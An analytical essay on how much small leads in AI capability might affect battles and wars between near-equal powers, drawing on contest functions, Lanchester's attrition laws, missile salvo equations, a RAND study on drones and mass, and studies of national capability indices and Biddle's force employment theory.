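# How Much Small Differences in AI Capability Matter to the Outcome of War

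## What it means for an outcome to be sensitive to AI capability

Armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, pick out targets, steer drones and plan operations. The United States and China are both investing heavily in it, and their best AI models are only months apart. How much two countries of otherwise similar strength should spend on AI, and how much risk they should take to get it sooner, depends partly on whether such a small lead could decide a battle or a war between them.

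In January 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy based on the premise that speed wins, and that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly. But later that year The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, called an American lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces need years to absorb the technology.

Hegseth's premise is about how fast a military moves, while the Cipher Brief's verdict is about how far ahead the models are. They could both be right if what matters is getting AI into service and the models themselves are nearly interchangeable. Examining each step between software and victory separately helps test whether that is so.

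### From a better model to a political result

A better AI model can help win a war only after engineers and officers turn it into something that troops use, such as a targeting tool or a drone. That system then has to win engagements, meaning single fights between units. The engagements have to add up to a won campaign, and the campaign has to bring about the political result for which the government went to war. So there are three gaps between two rivals: one between their AI models, one between their fielded forces, and one in outcomes. People who write about AI and war often infer the third gap from the first without examining the steps between them.

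A country's model lead is how long its best models precede equally capable ones in the other country. Its fielding delay is how long its armed forces take to use a capability effectively once it exists. Suppose country A has a model lead of six months but a fielding delay of four years, while country B's fielding delay is three years. B's troops then get the capability six months before A's do, even though B's models are worse. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, similarly told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage moves to whoever deploys them faster and connects them to real data and command systems.

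The last step, from winning campaigns to achieving political goals, can also fail. In *The More Dismal Science*, an international relations paper on military automation, Lindsay (2024) objects to treating military power as a production function that turns better AI into victory. Gunpowder and aircraft gave an advantage only to countries that rebuilt their doctrine and defence industries around them, and some of those countries still lost their wars. The United States had a far more advanced military than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but it failed to win decisively in any of them.

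Those are good examples of technology falling short of expectations, but they come from wars between very unequal sides, in which the weaker side often cared more about winning. They are weaker evidence about near-equal powers, meaning states close enough in overall military strength that either could plausibly win. If two such states both care a great deal about the stakes, their resolve may cancel out, and capability may matter more to the outcome.

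A small edge can also change the political result without any fighting. Lindsay uses the bargaining model of war, in which two states divide something they both want and each can fight if it dislikes the offer. Let the whole prize be worth 1, let *p* be A's chance of winning a war, and let *a* and *b* be the losses A and B would suffer from fighting. A will accept any share above *p* − *a*, and B will concede any share below *p* + *b*. If *p* rises by 10 percentage points, both limits rise by 10 points, and A can expect a better deal.

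But this works only if B knows that *p* has risen. As Lindsay points out, many plans for military AI depend on stealth and surprise, and revealing such a capability gives the rival a chance to counter it. A can't win concessions with an advantage it has to hide, and hiding it makes a war by miscalculation more likely. An advantage that matters a lot in battle could therefore have little effect on what A gains by negotiating.

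### Putting a number on sensitivity

Sensitivity here means how much the probability or size of victory changes when relative capability changes a little. Economists who study conflict express this with a contest function, a formula that turns two sides' relative strength into each side's probability of winning. Let *x* be one side's strength divided by the other's, so that *x* = 1.1 describes a side that is 10% stronger. The most common version is

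*p* = *x*^*m* / (1 + *x*^*m*)

where *p* is the first side's probability of winning. The economist Gordon Tullock used this formula to study rent-seeking, in which firms or interest groups spend money to win a favour from government. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applied the same reasoning to military combat, along with lawsuits, strikes and quarrels between siblings.

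The parameter of interest is the exponent *m*. Hirshleifer first called it the "mass effect parameter" but later, in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000), preferred "decisiveness parameter", and described it as scaling the degree to which a preponderance of force becomes a difference in success. "Decisiveness" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, where a decisive battle is one that settles a war. A high *m* means only that the stronger side wins reliably.

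This is the chance of victory for the stronger side at three values of *m*:

| Relative strength | *m* = 1 | *m* = 5 | *m* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 1.1 | 52.4% | 61.7% | 87.1% |
| *x* = 1.5 | 60.0% | 88.4% | over 99.9% |
| *x* = 2 | 66.7% | 97.0% | over 99.9% |

Most of the dispute about small leads concerns the top row. Two people can agree that one side is 10% stronger but disagree about whether that matters, because one assumes *m* is about 1 and the other assumes it is about 20.

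*Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) reviews a derivation of the formula above that explains what makes *m* high or low. Suppose each side's performance equals its military capacity multiplied by a random factor, and the side that performs better wins. If the random factor follows one particular distribution, the formula holds exactly, and *m* is higher when luck matters less. As *m* falls towards zero, the outcome approaches pure chance, regardless of capacity. As *m* grows without limit, the side with greater capacity becomes certain to win, however small its advantage.

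The formula also shows why a small gain in strength changes the probability of winning most when the two sides are equal. The odds of winning, *p* / (1 − *p*), are *x*^*m*, so a 1% gain in relative strength always improves the odds by about *m* percent, but its effect on the probability depends on the sides' relative strength beforehand. The slope of *p* against the logarithm of *x* is *m* × *p* × (1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of *m*/4 when *p* is one half. A 10% edge is about 0.095 on the logarithmic scale, so at *m* = 5 the slope at parity implies a gain of about 12 percentage points, close to the 11.7 in the table. At *m* = 20 this estimate is too high, because the curve flattens well before the edge reaches 10%. With *m* = 5, if a side already twice as strong as its opponent makes the same 10% improvement, its chances rise only from 97.0% to 98.1%.

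Two sides with equal arsenals may not have equal chances of winning, because a defender often has an advantage beyond its equipment. Jia and Skaperdas describe a version of the formula that accounts for this by multiplying each side's term by a constant. If the defender's constant is twice the attacker's and the two forces are equally capable, the odds are two to one in the defender's favor. A little extra capability then matters most when the attacker's measured capability is somewhat greater than the defender's.

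### Other shapes for the curve

The ratio formula is a convenient assumption, and Hirshleifer had doubts about it. He measured effort in plain units instead of logarithms, and on that scale the curve is steepest slightly below parity, at about 92% of the opponent's strength when *m* = 5. He thought this was wrong for war, where he believed a side gains enormously by going from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger. He also disliked the implication that a side that commits nothing loses everything, since a country that surrenders usually keeps something.

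His alternative makes the result depend on the difference between the two sides' efforts, through a logistic (S-shaped) curve that is steepest when the efforts are equal. He expected the ratio version to suit a nearly idealised battlefield, with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He thought the difference version would fit better where the loser has places to retreat to, or where information is poor and the winner gets tired.

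The choice between the ratio and difference formulas matters for AI because it changes how much a percentage edge affects the outcome as forces grow. If both sides double their strength, a 10% edge has the same effect as before under the ratio formula. Under the difference formula, that edge is now twice as many units, and the curve at parity is twice as steep in percentage terms. An arms race could then make small relative advantages more important even if neither side increased its percentage lead.

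Few people have tried to estimate *m* from real fighting. In *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, Hwang (2009) estimated it at about 0.70 for 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe, using the number of soldiers as the measure of strength, and at about 3.42 for 188 observations from the Second World War. A side 10% stronger would win 51.7% of the time at the first value and 58.1% at the second.

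The two estimates measure strength differently, so comparing them doesn't show that war became more decisive between 1600 and 1945, though it may have. The wartime data give ratios of combat power, which is meant to capture more than headcount, and a cruder measure of strength tends to push the estimate of *m* down. Jia and Skaperdas also note that the historians who coded much of the available battle data already knew who had won, which could push the estimate up. The values give a rough sense of scale for battles, but they don't describe whole wars, and none of the battles involved AI.

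### How an edge shrinks or grows along the chain

Putting a number on sensitivity lets us follow a small advantage from one step to the next. The figures here are illustrative.

An advantage in AI is diluted because the strength of a fielded force also depends on training, ammunition and everything else an army needs. If a 1% improvement in models raises the force's strength by only 0.3%, a side whose models are 10% better by some relevant measure has a force about 2.9% stronger. At *m* = 5, that force wins an engagement 53.6% of the time, compared with 61.7% if it were 10% stronger.

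Small advantages compound over repeated engagements. Suppose a campaign consists of 101 engagements and goes to whichever side wins more of them. If *m* = 1 in each engagement, a side that is 10% stronger wins only 52.4% of engagements on average, but it wins the campaign about 68% of the time. The effective *m* for the whole campaign is about 8 near parity, even though *m* is still 1 for each engagement.

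That calculation assumes that the engagements are independent and equally important, and that the losing side doesn't adapt or pull back. Real campaigns break all of these assumptions, so the result could be too high or too low. Hirshleifer thought that early success makes later success more likely, so one side will probably dominate in the long run unless the decisiveness parameter is fairly low. An opponent that copies the winner's methods halfway through would make that dominance less likely.

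So a single value of *m* for "war" doesn't mean much unless we know which step it describes. An engagement can be close to a coin toss while the campaign around it is quite predictable. A campaign can also be harder to predict than its engagements, since one side's drones might beat the other's nearly every time while the campaign's outcome depends on shipping or fuel.

### Why AI capability has no military unit

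All of this assumes that we can give *x* a value. Tanks and soldiers can at least be counted, but AI capability is much harder to measure because the term "AI" covers many systems that do different jobs. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that debates about military AI should name the specific system, since the problems of one kind often don't apply to another. They quote the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine because it makes other things work better in many different settings.

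Target-finding is one of those places. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone imagery for vehicles and structures, and language models search intercepted messages, so gun crews spend less time waiting for targets. If a drone or missile loses its link to the human operator, software can take over the final approach, which should raise the share of shots that hit. Planning tools rank possible courses of action for a headquarters, and similar software can support logistics. AI can also replace crews, either in single autonomous vehicles or in swarms that act together, so a country can field more units than it has people trained to operate them.

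Cyber operations also belong on the list, although they work by attacking the computers that the enemy's forces depend on. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, described "a whole portfolio" of AI threats to The Cipher Brief and counted cyber operations separately from the race for military applications.

These routes change different quantities in a fight. Replacing crews mainly adds units. Better target-finding and guidance raise fighting effectiveness, the rate at which one unit destroys enemy units. Planning affects which forces meet, and where. There is no fixed way to convert between these quantities, and a model that scores 10% higher on a programming test does not give anyone *x* = 1.1. Even a 10% improvement at a military task such as recognising tanks could help an army a great deal if it has plenty of shells but can't find the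 tanks, and not at all if it is short of shells.

A single product can combine several of these abilities. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform from the software company Palantir that draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media posts. Vision models track objects in the images, and language models process the text. Palantir says operators can set rules for automatic alerts and query the system in plain English. A better language model would improve one part of this system. How much it would help a commander depends on the sensors, the alert rules and whether anyone acts on the result.

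The value of a more capable model also depends on whether forces can connect to it. The Cipher Brief reports that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides its models only through the cloud, so nobody can build them into weapons or the equipment that troops carry. A lead in cloud models might help a headquarters with a good connection but not a drone whose link the enemy has jammed.

### What each kind of evidence can measure

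No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain. Records of when rival models appear and how long armies take to adopt them are evidence only about the step from models to fielded forces. Contests between AI systems come closest to measuring *m* cleanly, since an experimenter can hold everything equal except the software, but they are games with fixed rules. Statistics of past battles describe real fighting but use crude measures of strength.

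Simulations and wargames let a designer improve one side and leave everything else alone, but the designer has to build in many of the assumptions that drive the result. Recent wars show AI being used in combat, but no one can observe how the same war would have gone if one side had lacked it. For systems far more capable than today's, there are only arguments, of widely varying quality, about what they might do. Models and experiments on racing examine how people behave when they believe, rightly or wrongly, that a lead matters.

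Combat equations are the simplest place to start. They leave out politics and most of what makes war confusing, but within those limits they show exactly how much a small edge in fighting effectiveness is worth compared with a small edge in numbers. The best-known of them, which the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed during the First World War, also make the outcome most sensitive to small differences in strength. Hirshleifer treats them as the limiting case in which *m* is infinite and the stronger force, after adjustment for its effectiveness, is certain to win.

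## What the equations of attrition say about a small edge

Lanchester's equations describe attrition, in which two forces wear each other down until one has nothing left. Their four quantities are the number of units on each side and the rate at which each side's units destroy the enemy's. According to *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005), Lanchester meant the equations to describe air combat but first applied them to Nelson's tactics at Trafalgar.

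### The square law

Call the two sides red and green, with *R* and *G* units left at any moment. Each red unit destroys *r* green units per hour, and each green unit destroys *g* red ones, so *r* and *g* are the two sides' fighting effectiveness. If every unit can see an enemy and aim at it, a side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting and how well they shoot:

d*R*/d*t* = −*gG* and d*G*/d*t* = −*rR*

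Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and gives d*R*/d*G* = *gG*/*rR*, which rearranges to *rR* d*R* = *gG* d*G*. Integrating both sides and doubling the result gives

*rR*² − *gG*² = constant

Both terms shrink as units die, but the difference between them never changes. If the difference is positive at the start, red can't reach zero first, because the difference would then be negative. So the side with the larger fighting strength wins, where a side's fighting strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers.

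Numbers enter twice because an extra unit adds firepower and also gives the enemy another target, which lowers the risk to every other unit on its side. Better aim only adds firepower. In an example that MacKay chose to resemble Kursk, the 1943 tank battle between Germany and the Soviet Union, red has twice as many units as green, but green's are three times as effective. Red's strength is then 4 (2² × 1) against green's 3 (1² × 3), and red wins with half its units left.

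### The linear law

Units often can't aim at anything in particular. Artillery may fire into a wood where the gunners know that enemy tanks are hiding, and the number of hits then depends on how many tanks are in the wood as well as on how many guns are firing. If both sides fight like this, each side's losses are proportional to both forces:

d*R*/d*t* = −*gRG* and d*G*/d*t* = −*rRG*

Here *r* and *g* also account for the size of the area under fire. Dividing as before gives d*R*/d*G* = *g*/*r*, so *rR* − *gG* is constant, and a side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its numbers, without squaring them. Lanchester reached the same law for ancient hand-to-hand combat by assuming that each side killed at a constant rate, because extra men behind the front could not fight.

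*Drones and the changing character of war*, an article published by the US Army War College, links the difference between the laws to the machine guns and artillery of the First World War. Doubling the size of a force had previously doubled its power, but with the new weapons it quadrupled that power.

### What a 10% edge is worth

Let both sides start with 100 units, and let red's be 10% more effective. Under the square law the constant is 1.1 × 100² − 100² = 1,000. When green has no units left, 1.1 × *R*² must equal 1,000, so red has about 30 units. Under the linear law the constant is 110 − 100 = 10, and red finishes with about 9. The same arithmetic works for other edges:

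| Edge in effectiveness | Red survivors, square law | Red survivors, linear law | Extra green units that cancel the edge, square law | Extra green units that cancel the edge, linear law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 10% | 30 | 9 | 4.9% | 10% |
| 50% | 58 | 33 | 22.5% | 50% |

Small edges look enormous in the survivor columns, where a 1% improvement turns mutual destruction into a victory with a tenth of the force intact. But the last two columns, which come from the same equations, show how few extra units are needed to counter a small edge. If both sides aim their fire, green can cancel red's 10% edge by fielding 105 units instead of 100.

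The survivor figures also depend on green fighting to the last unit. If green retreats after losing 30 of its 100 units, red has lost 27 and has 73 left under either law. A commander would probably call that a draw. Most of the difference between the sides builds up late in the battle, when red's advantage in numbers makes that advantage grow faster, so an opponent that retreats early avoids it.

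Position matters as much as the edge does. In the Kursk-like example, if green can catch the two halves of the red force one after the other, green wins with 58% of its units left. A much smaller split cancels a 10% edge in effectiveness. Under the square law, if just five of red's 100 units arrive late and fight separately from the other 95, red's strength falls from 11,000 to 1.1 × (95² + 5²) = 9,955, which is below green's 10,000.

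Armies rarely upgrade every unit at once. MacKay shows that the strength of a mixed force equals its average effectiveness multiplied by the square of its total number of units. If a fifth of red's units receive software that makes them 50% more effective, the force's strength rises by 10%. He also warns that planners often make the mistake of weighting units by their "fighting power" before counting them, so that 1,000 troops and 20 tanks worth 30 men each become 1,600 units. Treating software that makes drones 10% more effective as if it were 10% more drones is the same mistake, and it overstates the gain in strength as 21% instead of 10%.

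### Adding chance

In these equations the stronger side always wins, but real shots sometimes miss. A random version of the square law accounts for this, so the stronger side can lose. Units die one at a time, and the chance that the next casualty is green is *rR*/(*rR* + *gG*), which is red's share of all the killing power on the field.

We can calculate how often by giving each side its own clock, which runs through a random wait before each of that side's losses. The average wait is *gG* before green's next loss and *rR* before red's. These waits aren't real time, but if they are exponentially distributed, they give the right probability for every casualty. The side whose clock finishes first has run out of units. The mathematicians John Kingman and Stanislav Volkov used this kind of separation in 2003 to solve the equal-skill case, called the OK Corral model after the 1881 gunfight in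 Arizona.

If each side starts with *N* units, green's clock runs for about *gN*²/2 on average and red's for about *rN*²/2. If *g* is 1 and red's edge is *d* (0.1 for 10%), red's clock runs longer by about *dN*²/2 on average, and the standard deviation of the difference is about √(2*N*³/3). Dividing the average difference by the standard deviation gives *d*√(3*N*/8), and red's chance of winning is roughly the standard normal distribution function at that value.

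For a 10% edge, this original calculation gives red a 58% chance of winning with 10 units a side, 73% with 100 and 97% with 1,000. A slightly more careful approximation lowers these figures by up to one percentage point. Luck averages out over many casualties, so the same edge is far more reliable in a large battle than in a small one. Near parity, the effective decisiveness parameter *m* is close to the square root of *N*, or about 3 for ten ships and 32 for a thousand drones.

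That prediction is badly wrong for real armies. With 10,000 soldiers on each side, it gives an *m* of about 100 for effectiveness and about 200 for numbers, which are squared in the equations. Hwang's estimates of *m* from real battles were below 4 for both.

Part of the discrepancy must come from crude data, but treating casualties as independent is also a very strong assumption. Bad weather, a surprise attack or a foolish order affects thousands of soldiers at once, and such luck doesn't average out. Suppose shared luck typically moves red's relative effectiveness by about 30% in either direction. With 1,000 units a side, red's chance of winning then drops from 97% to about 62%, and larger forces don't raise it.

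Shared luck could be especially important for autonomous weapons. A thousand drones that run the same software have the same flaws, so a jamming method or decoy that defeats one may defeat most of them. In this calculation, they might behave more like a few dozen independent units than a thousand. Nobody knows the right number, which could matter more than whether one side's software is 10% better on average.

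### Missile salvos

Lanchester's laws describe forces that wear each other down continuously, but warships fire missiles in volleys and try to shoot down incoming ones. In 1995 the American naval tactician Wayne Hughes published equations for this kind of fight. *Drones and the changing character of war* presents his equations and Lanchester's laws as the two governing theories of mass on the battlefield.

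The number of ships a fleet loses in one salvo is the number of missiles that hit it divided by the number of hits that put a ship out of action. The missiles that hit are the accurate ones fired at it minus the ones it intercepts. In a battle between two fleets of 10 ships, each ship might fire 4 accurate missiles, intercept 3, and be out of action after 2 hits. Each fleet then faces 40 missiles, intercepts 30, and loses 5 ships to the 10 that get through.

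If one fleet becomes 10% better at both firing and interception, it sends 44 missiles against a defence that stops 30, and sinks 7 ships. It stops 33 of the 40 missiles fired at it and loses 3.5 ships, where half a ship means heavy damage. In the second salvo, its remaining 6.5 ships sink the other fleet's last 3 without further loss. It ends the battle with 65% of its force, compared with 30% for the same edge under the square law.

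The subtraction is what makes the result so sensitive. Only 10 of the original 40 missiles got through, so 4 more accurate missiles raise the number of hits by 40%. How much this matters depends on how good the defences are to begin with:

| Missiles each ship intercepts | Ships each equal fleet loses | Losses of a fleet 10% better at firing and interception | Losses of its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
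| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

When defences are weak, both fleets have far more missiles than they need, so in a simultaneous exchange each destroys the other completely and a 10% edge makes no difference. A small edge can decide which fleet survives when defences are good enough to stop most of a salvo. Software that guides missiles or coordinates interceptors would be most valuable in that case.

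The opponent can still counter the better fleet effectively by adding ships. If it adds an eleventh ship, each side loses 5.5 ships in the first salvo, leaving the opponent with 5.5 and the better fleet with 4.5. The extra ship increases the opponent's firing and interception by 10% each, and it gives the better fleet one more ship to sink.

### RAND's case for numbers over quality

The same trade between quality and numbers is central to *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), a study for RAND, an American research organisation that works closely with the US military. The study divides war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. For the first, Burdette and colleagues use the square law and a case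 from 1945.

RAND estimates that Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had a lethality advantage of roughly 9 to 1 over the American P-51D Mustang, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. The square root of 9 is 3, so the Americans needed three times as many aircraft to cancel even that advantage. The RAND analysts suggest that 9 to 1 is probably about the largest quality advantage a side can get against a sophisticated peer.

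Autonomous aircraft are cheap enough to buy in large numbers. According to ScienceBlog, RAND estimated that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. Autonomous aircraft need no ejection seat, life support or pilot training, and a force can store them for years like missiles, with occasional tests.

A side that had to overcome a 9 to 1 disadvantage could therefore buy three times as many aircraft as its opponent for about 64% of what the opponent spends. RAND's analysts stress that this is the reverse of the past, when the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more overall.

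That saving depends on the square law. Under the linear law, overcoming 9 to 1 takes nine times as many aircraft, and the side with the cheap drones must spend 1.9 times as much as its opponent. ScienceBlog illustrates RAND's finding with 300 advanced autonomous jets against 950 simpler drones, and reports that the drones win "every time". The drones do win under the square law, with about 304 left. But the article also describes the jets as killing nine drones for each jet lost. If the jets could keep up that exchange rate while outnumbered three to one, the linear law would apply, and the jets would win with about 194 left.

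MacKay gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. When a few superior units fight a crowd, they can easily find targets, while most of the crowd can't bring its weapons to bear. In his version of this case, each jet faces only as much fire as a single drone could direct at it. By the time the drones have destroyed 150 of the 300 jets, only 229 of the 950 drones are left. If the fight then returns to the ordinary square law, the jets win with 129 survivors. The moment of the switch is arbitrary, but the reversal shows that RAND's result depends on the swarm coordinating well enough to use its numbers, which better AI might make possible.

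The claim that 9 to 1 is a ceiling is weaker, since it rests on a judgement about one pair of aircraft, neither of which had any software. But RAND's broader point doesn't require such a high figure, because two near-equal powers are unlikely to be anywhere near 9 to 1.

Under the square law, a tiny difference in numbers can decide a battle between evenly matched sides. Against 200 aircraft that are each four times as lethal, 401 drones win with 28 left, but 399 drones lose and 14 aircraft survive. Cutting costs also helps more than improving performance. A side that makes its drones 10% cheaper can buy 11% more of them and gains 23% in fighting strength, while one that makes them 10% more lethal gains only 10%. If two countries have AI models of nearly the same quality, the one with cheaper factories could easily have the advantage.

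Mass can also make a small edge matter more, because it reduces the role of luck. If a thousand drones replaced a few dozen crewed jets, a small edge in software would decide the battle more reliably, provided that the drones didn't all fail together. The other side could still cancel that edge by buying 5% more drones.

### Hiding, command and cyber defence

Hiding affects which law applies. MacKay gives the example of tanks that disperse and hide at the edge of a wood, so that the enemy has to use unaimed fire while the tanks can still aim. Suppose two forces of 100 have equally good weapons, only green is hidden, and red's fire starts out as deadly as green's. As green loses units, red's unaimed fire hits less often, while each surviving green unit shoots as well as before.

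The equations for this case are d*R*/d*t* = −*G* and d*G*/d*t* = −*RG*/100, so *R*²/2 − 100*G* stays constant. Green wins with 50 units left. If both sides could aim, green's units would have to be a third more effective than red's to win by that much. An advantage in hiding or finding can therefore outweigh a fairly large advantage in accuracy, at least when it stops the other side from aiming.

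AI helps militaries find enemy forces by quickly combining data from many sensors. The RAND analysts expect the hiding side to respond with what they call "fog of war machines", software that runs a continuous deception campaign. According to ScienceBlog, these systems could direct physical and electronic decoys, send fake radio traffic and move troops while satellites are out of view. They might also reveal some real forces to add to the confusion.

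This idea predates the current generation of AI models. A 2019 essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, argued that AI could design scenes that made no sense to human or machine analysts, and that a military could build them from decoys, false signals and carefully placed real equipment. Software that detects fakes would help little, because it needs genuine signals for comparison, and the military could plant signs of fakery in its own genuine signals.

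RAND's analysts add that combining sensor data into one coherent picture is NP-hard, which means that no known method is sure to find the exact answer quickly as the problem grows. They also note that even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have. The second point is stronger, because NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst case, and engineers solve many such problems well enough in practice. A finder that locates only 70% of the enemy's tanks can still direct aimed fire at most of them. These arguments make it unlikely that AI will end concealment, but we can't tell from them which side will usually be ahead.

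According to the RAND study, armed forces will probably keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the goals and local units choose how to reach them. Headquarters and front-line units each know things the other doesn't, and faster thinking at both levels won't change that, particularly if the enemy is jamming the links between them. This is a reason not to rely on a single brilliant headquarters or fully independent swarms, even if AI might seem to favour one of them.

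A simple model by MacKay gives a rough idea of what better staff work is worth. It divides a force into fighting and support units, and assumes that fighting units become more effective as the amount of support per fighting unit rises. If 10% more support makes each fighting unit about 5% more effective, the best split is one headquarters for every three fighting companies. If that assumption is right, planning software that made every headquarters 10% more productive would make the force about 5% more effective, and an enemy could cancel the gain with 2.4% more units.

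In the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45, the Allies used about 0.8 support units per fighting unit and the Germans about 0.5, yet MacKay finds that the two forces' overall effectiveness per unit was about the same. If the Allied ratio was the best one for the Allies, moving to the German ratio would have reduced their effectiveness by only about 2%. This is a fitted illustration, not a measurement of staff quality, but it suggests that quite different ways of organising a force can work about equally well.

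Cyber operations fit these equations poorly, since one successful attack could disable many units at once. At present the attacker has an advantage, because it needs to find only one weakness while the defender has to protect everything. RAND's analysts think AI could reduce that advantage in the long run, mainly by helping programmers write code with fewer weaknesses. They don't expect attackers to lose all access, and they point out that AI security tools are themselves targets. An enemy that took over the AI monitoring a network could move freely through the whole network.

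According to Homeland Security Newswire, RAND advises the United States to plan for sophisticated opponents that adapt, and not to hope that moving first in AI will give it an "unassailable" advantage. RAND recommends spending on mass and deception instead, including cheap uncrewed aircraft that don't need runways. It also treats the use of AI as an organisational problem as much as a technical one. ScienceBlog reports the study's conclusion that the advantage may go to the side that manages the change best, regardless of which side has the cleverest algorithm.

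### How well the equations fit real battles

Researchers have compared Lanchester's laws with detailed records from a few battles, including Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and Kursk. MacKay says the fit "seems not to be so good", which he thinks is to be expected. The square law describes constant slaughter with no tactics, and hardly anyone would keep accurate daily records in such conditions. The good records that exist more often describe a series of different small engagements, and a single pair of equations can't be expected to fit them all.

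Jerome Bracken, who studied the Ardennes, proposed a more flexible model in 1995. It lets the data determine how strongly each side's numbers affect the losses:

d*R*/d*t* = −*gR*^*q* *G*^*p* and d*G*/d*t* = −*rR*^*p* *G*^*q*

The exponent *p* sets how fast a side's losses rise with the enemy's numbers, and *q* sets how fast they rise with the side's own numbers. Dividing and integrating as before shows that *rR*^*α* − *gG*^*α* is constant, where *α* = 1 + *p* − *q*. With *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, *α* is 2, which gives the square law. With *p* = *q* = 1, *α* is 1, which gives the linear law (MacKay's paper misprints this value as 0). The higher *α* is, the more numbers matter compared with effectiveness.

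Analysts who fitted this model to various battles found an enormous variety of best values for *p* and *q*, and the values also depended on how they measured numbers and effectiveness. One analysis of a range of battles, by Dean Hartley, suggests *p* = 0.45 and *q* = 0.75, so *α* is 0.7. Numbers would then count for less than they do even under the linear law. For two forces of 100, one of them 10% more effective, the choice of *α* has large consequences:

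| *α* | Survivors on the better side | Extra enemy units that cancel the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | 30 | 4.9% |
| 1 (linear law) | 9 | 10% |
| 0.7 (Hartley's values) | 3 | 14.6% |

With Hartley's values, a side with a 10% edge wins but has hardly any survivors. However, cancelling that edge takes three times as many extra units as it does under the square law. RAND's case for mass would be much weaker, since overcoming a 9 to 1 disadvantage would take about 23 times as many aircraft instead of three times.

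These fits describe losses in battles between human armies, mostly in the 1940s, and we can't infer *α* for drone swarms from them. A fight between large numbers of sensors and guided weapons might be closer to aimed fire than Kursk was, or further from it because of deception. MacKay concludes that a model whose exponents vary so much is of little use for predicting a particular battle.

Forecasting what a 10% edge would achieve also requires knowing the ratio of *r* to *g* to within a few percent. Analysts usually estimate *r* and *g* from the losses in the battle they are trying to explain, which nobody knows before the fighting starts.

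## What past battles and wars show about capability and victory

Governments can't know *r* and *g* before a war, but they know roughly how many soldiers, factories and people each side has. Political scientists have spent decades testing whether such figures predict who wins.

### Resources on paper

The usual measure is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). According to *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, it combines a country's shares of six world totals: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, population and urban population. Researchers compare two countries using the capability ratio, which is one side's score divided by the sum of both scores. This is the contest function with *m* = 1, so treating the ratio as a chance of winning means assuming that capability has a fairly weak effect.

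Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested the capability ratio on militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to full wars. It predicted their outcomes barely better than random guessing.

They then used the same underlying data to build a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score. They trained several machine-learning models to predict how past disputes ended, using the six components as separate inputs instead of combining them first. They then combined the models' predictions into one, an approach called ensemble learning. The resulting score estimates how likely country A is to win if it fights country B.

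The DOE score predicted outcomes about ten times better than the capability ratio, but its improvement over a simple guess could still be small. If the ratio removed 1% of the error in that guess, for example, the score would remove about 10%. When Carroll and Kenkel put their score into the models from 18 earlier studies that had controlled for power, it usually improved the fit, including on data that the models had not been fitted to.

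Their result shows that part of the apparent randomness of war came from a poor measure. Suppose one country has 2% of the world total for each of the six components. Another has 3% of the people, city-dwellers and soldiers but only 1% of the military spending, steel production and energy use. Both have a CINC score of 2%, although the second country's army is larger and much more poorly equipped. A model given the components separately can learn whether that difference matters.

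None of the components covers training, tactics or software. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington research institute, calls putting numbers on national power "fraught with methodological difficulty". *Deficiency of Disparity*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University, similarly argues that theories relying on CINC or national income are poor at predicting particular wars because power projection, doctrine, geopolitical constraints and readiness strongly influence the result.

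Income per person may be a better guide to who wins. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), the political scientist Michael Beckley examined 381 battles fought since 1900 and found that income per person was the best single predictor of the winner, while raw material resources predicted the winner no better than chance. Richer countries tend to have better technology, infrastructure and education, so the finding suggests that capability matters a great deal when it is measured in a way that reflects quality. But the finding can't separate the effect of technology from that of education, and it is little help in predicting the winner between two equally rich countries.

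### Biddle's missing variable

*Military Power* (2004), by the military analyst Stephen Biddle, is the best-known attempt to explain why resources predict so little. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), Biddle sorted theories of victory into those based on superior numbers, better technology, and force employment, which is the doctrine and tactics an army uses in the field.

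Biddle found that the standard measures of capability predicted real military outcomes no better than a coin flip. Detailed expert forecasts have also failed badly. Before the 1991 Gulf War, he notes, the closest estimate of American casualties was more than twice the actual number, and most estimates were over ten times too high. Forecasts this inaccurate are of little use for estimating the effect of a 10% edge in capability.

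Biddle's explanation begins with firepower. By 1914, moving large groups of soldiers across open ground had become suicidal, and later weapons only extended the distance at which exposed soldiers could be killed. Armies that coped used what he calls the modern system. Soldiers use cover and concealment, spread out, and move in small independent units while others fire to keep the enemy's heads down. Infantry, armour and artillery protect one another, and commanders keep reserves behind a deep defence.

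Cover and dispersion reduce the value of better weapons. Suppose a barrage kills half of the troops exposed to it. If 1,000 soldiers cross open ground, it kills 500, and a barrage that is 10% more lethal kills 550. If cover and dispersion leave only a tenth of them exposed, the two barrages kill 50 and 55. The second barrage is still 10% more lethal, but it kills only five more soldiers, and the dispersed force has time to adapt.

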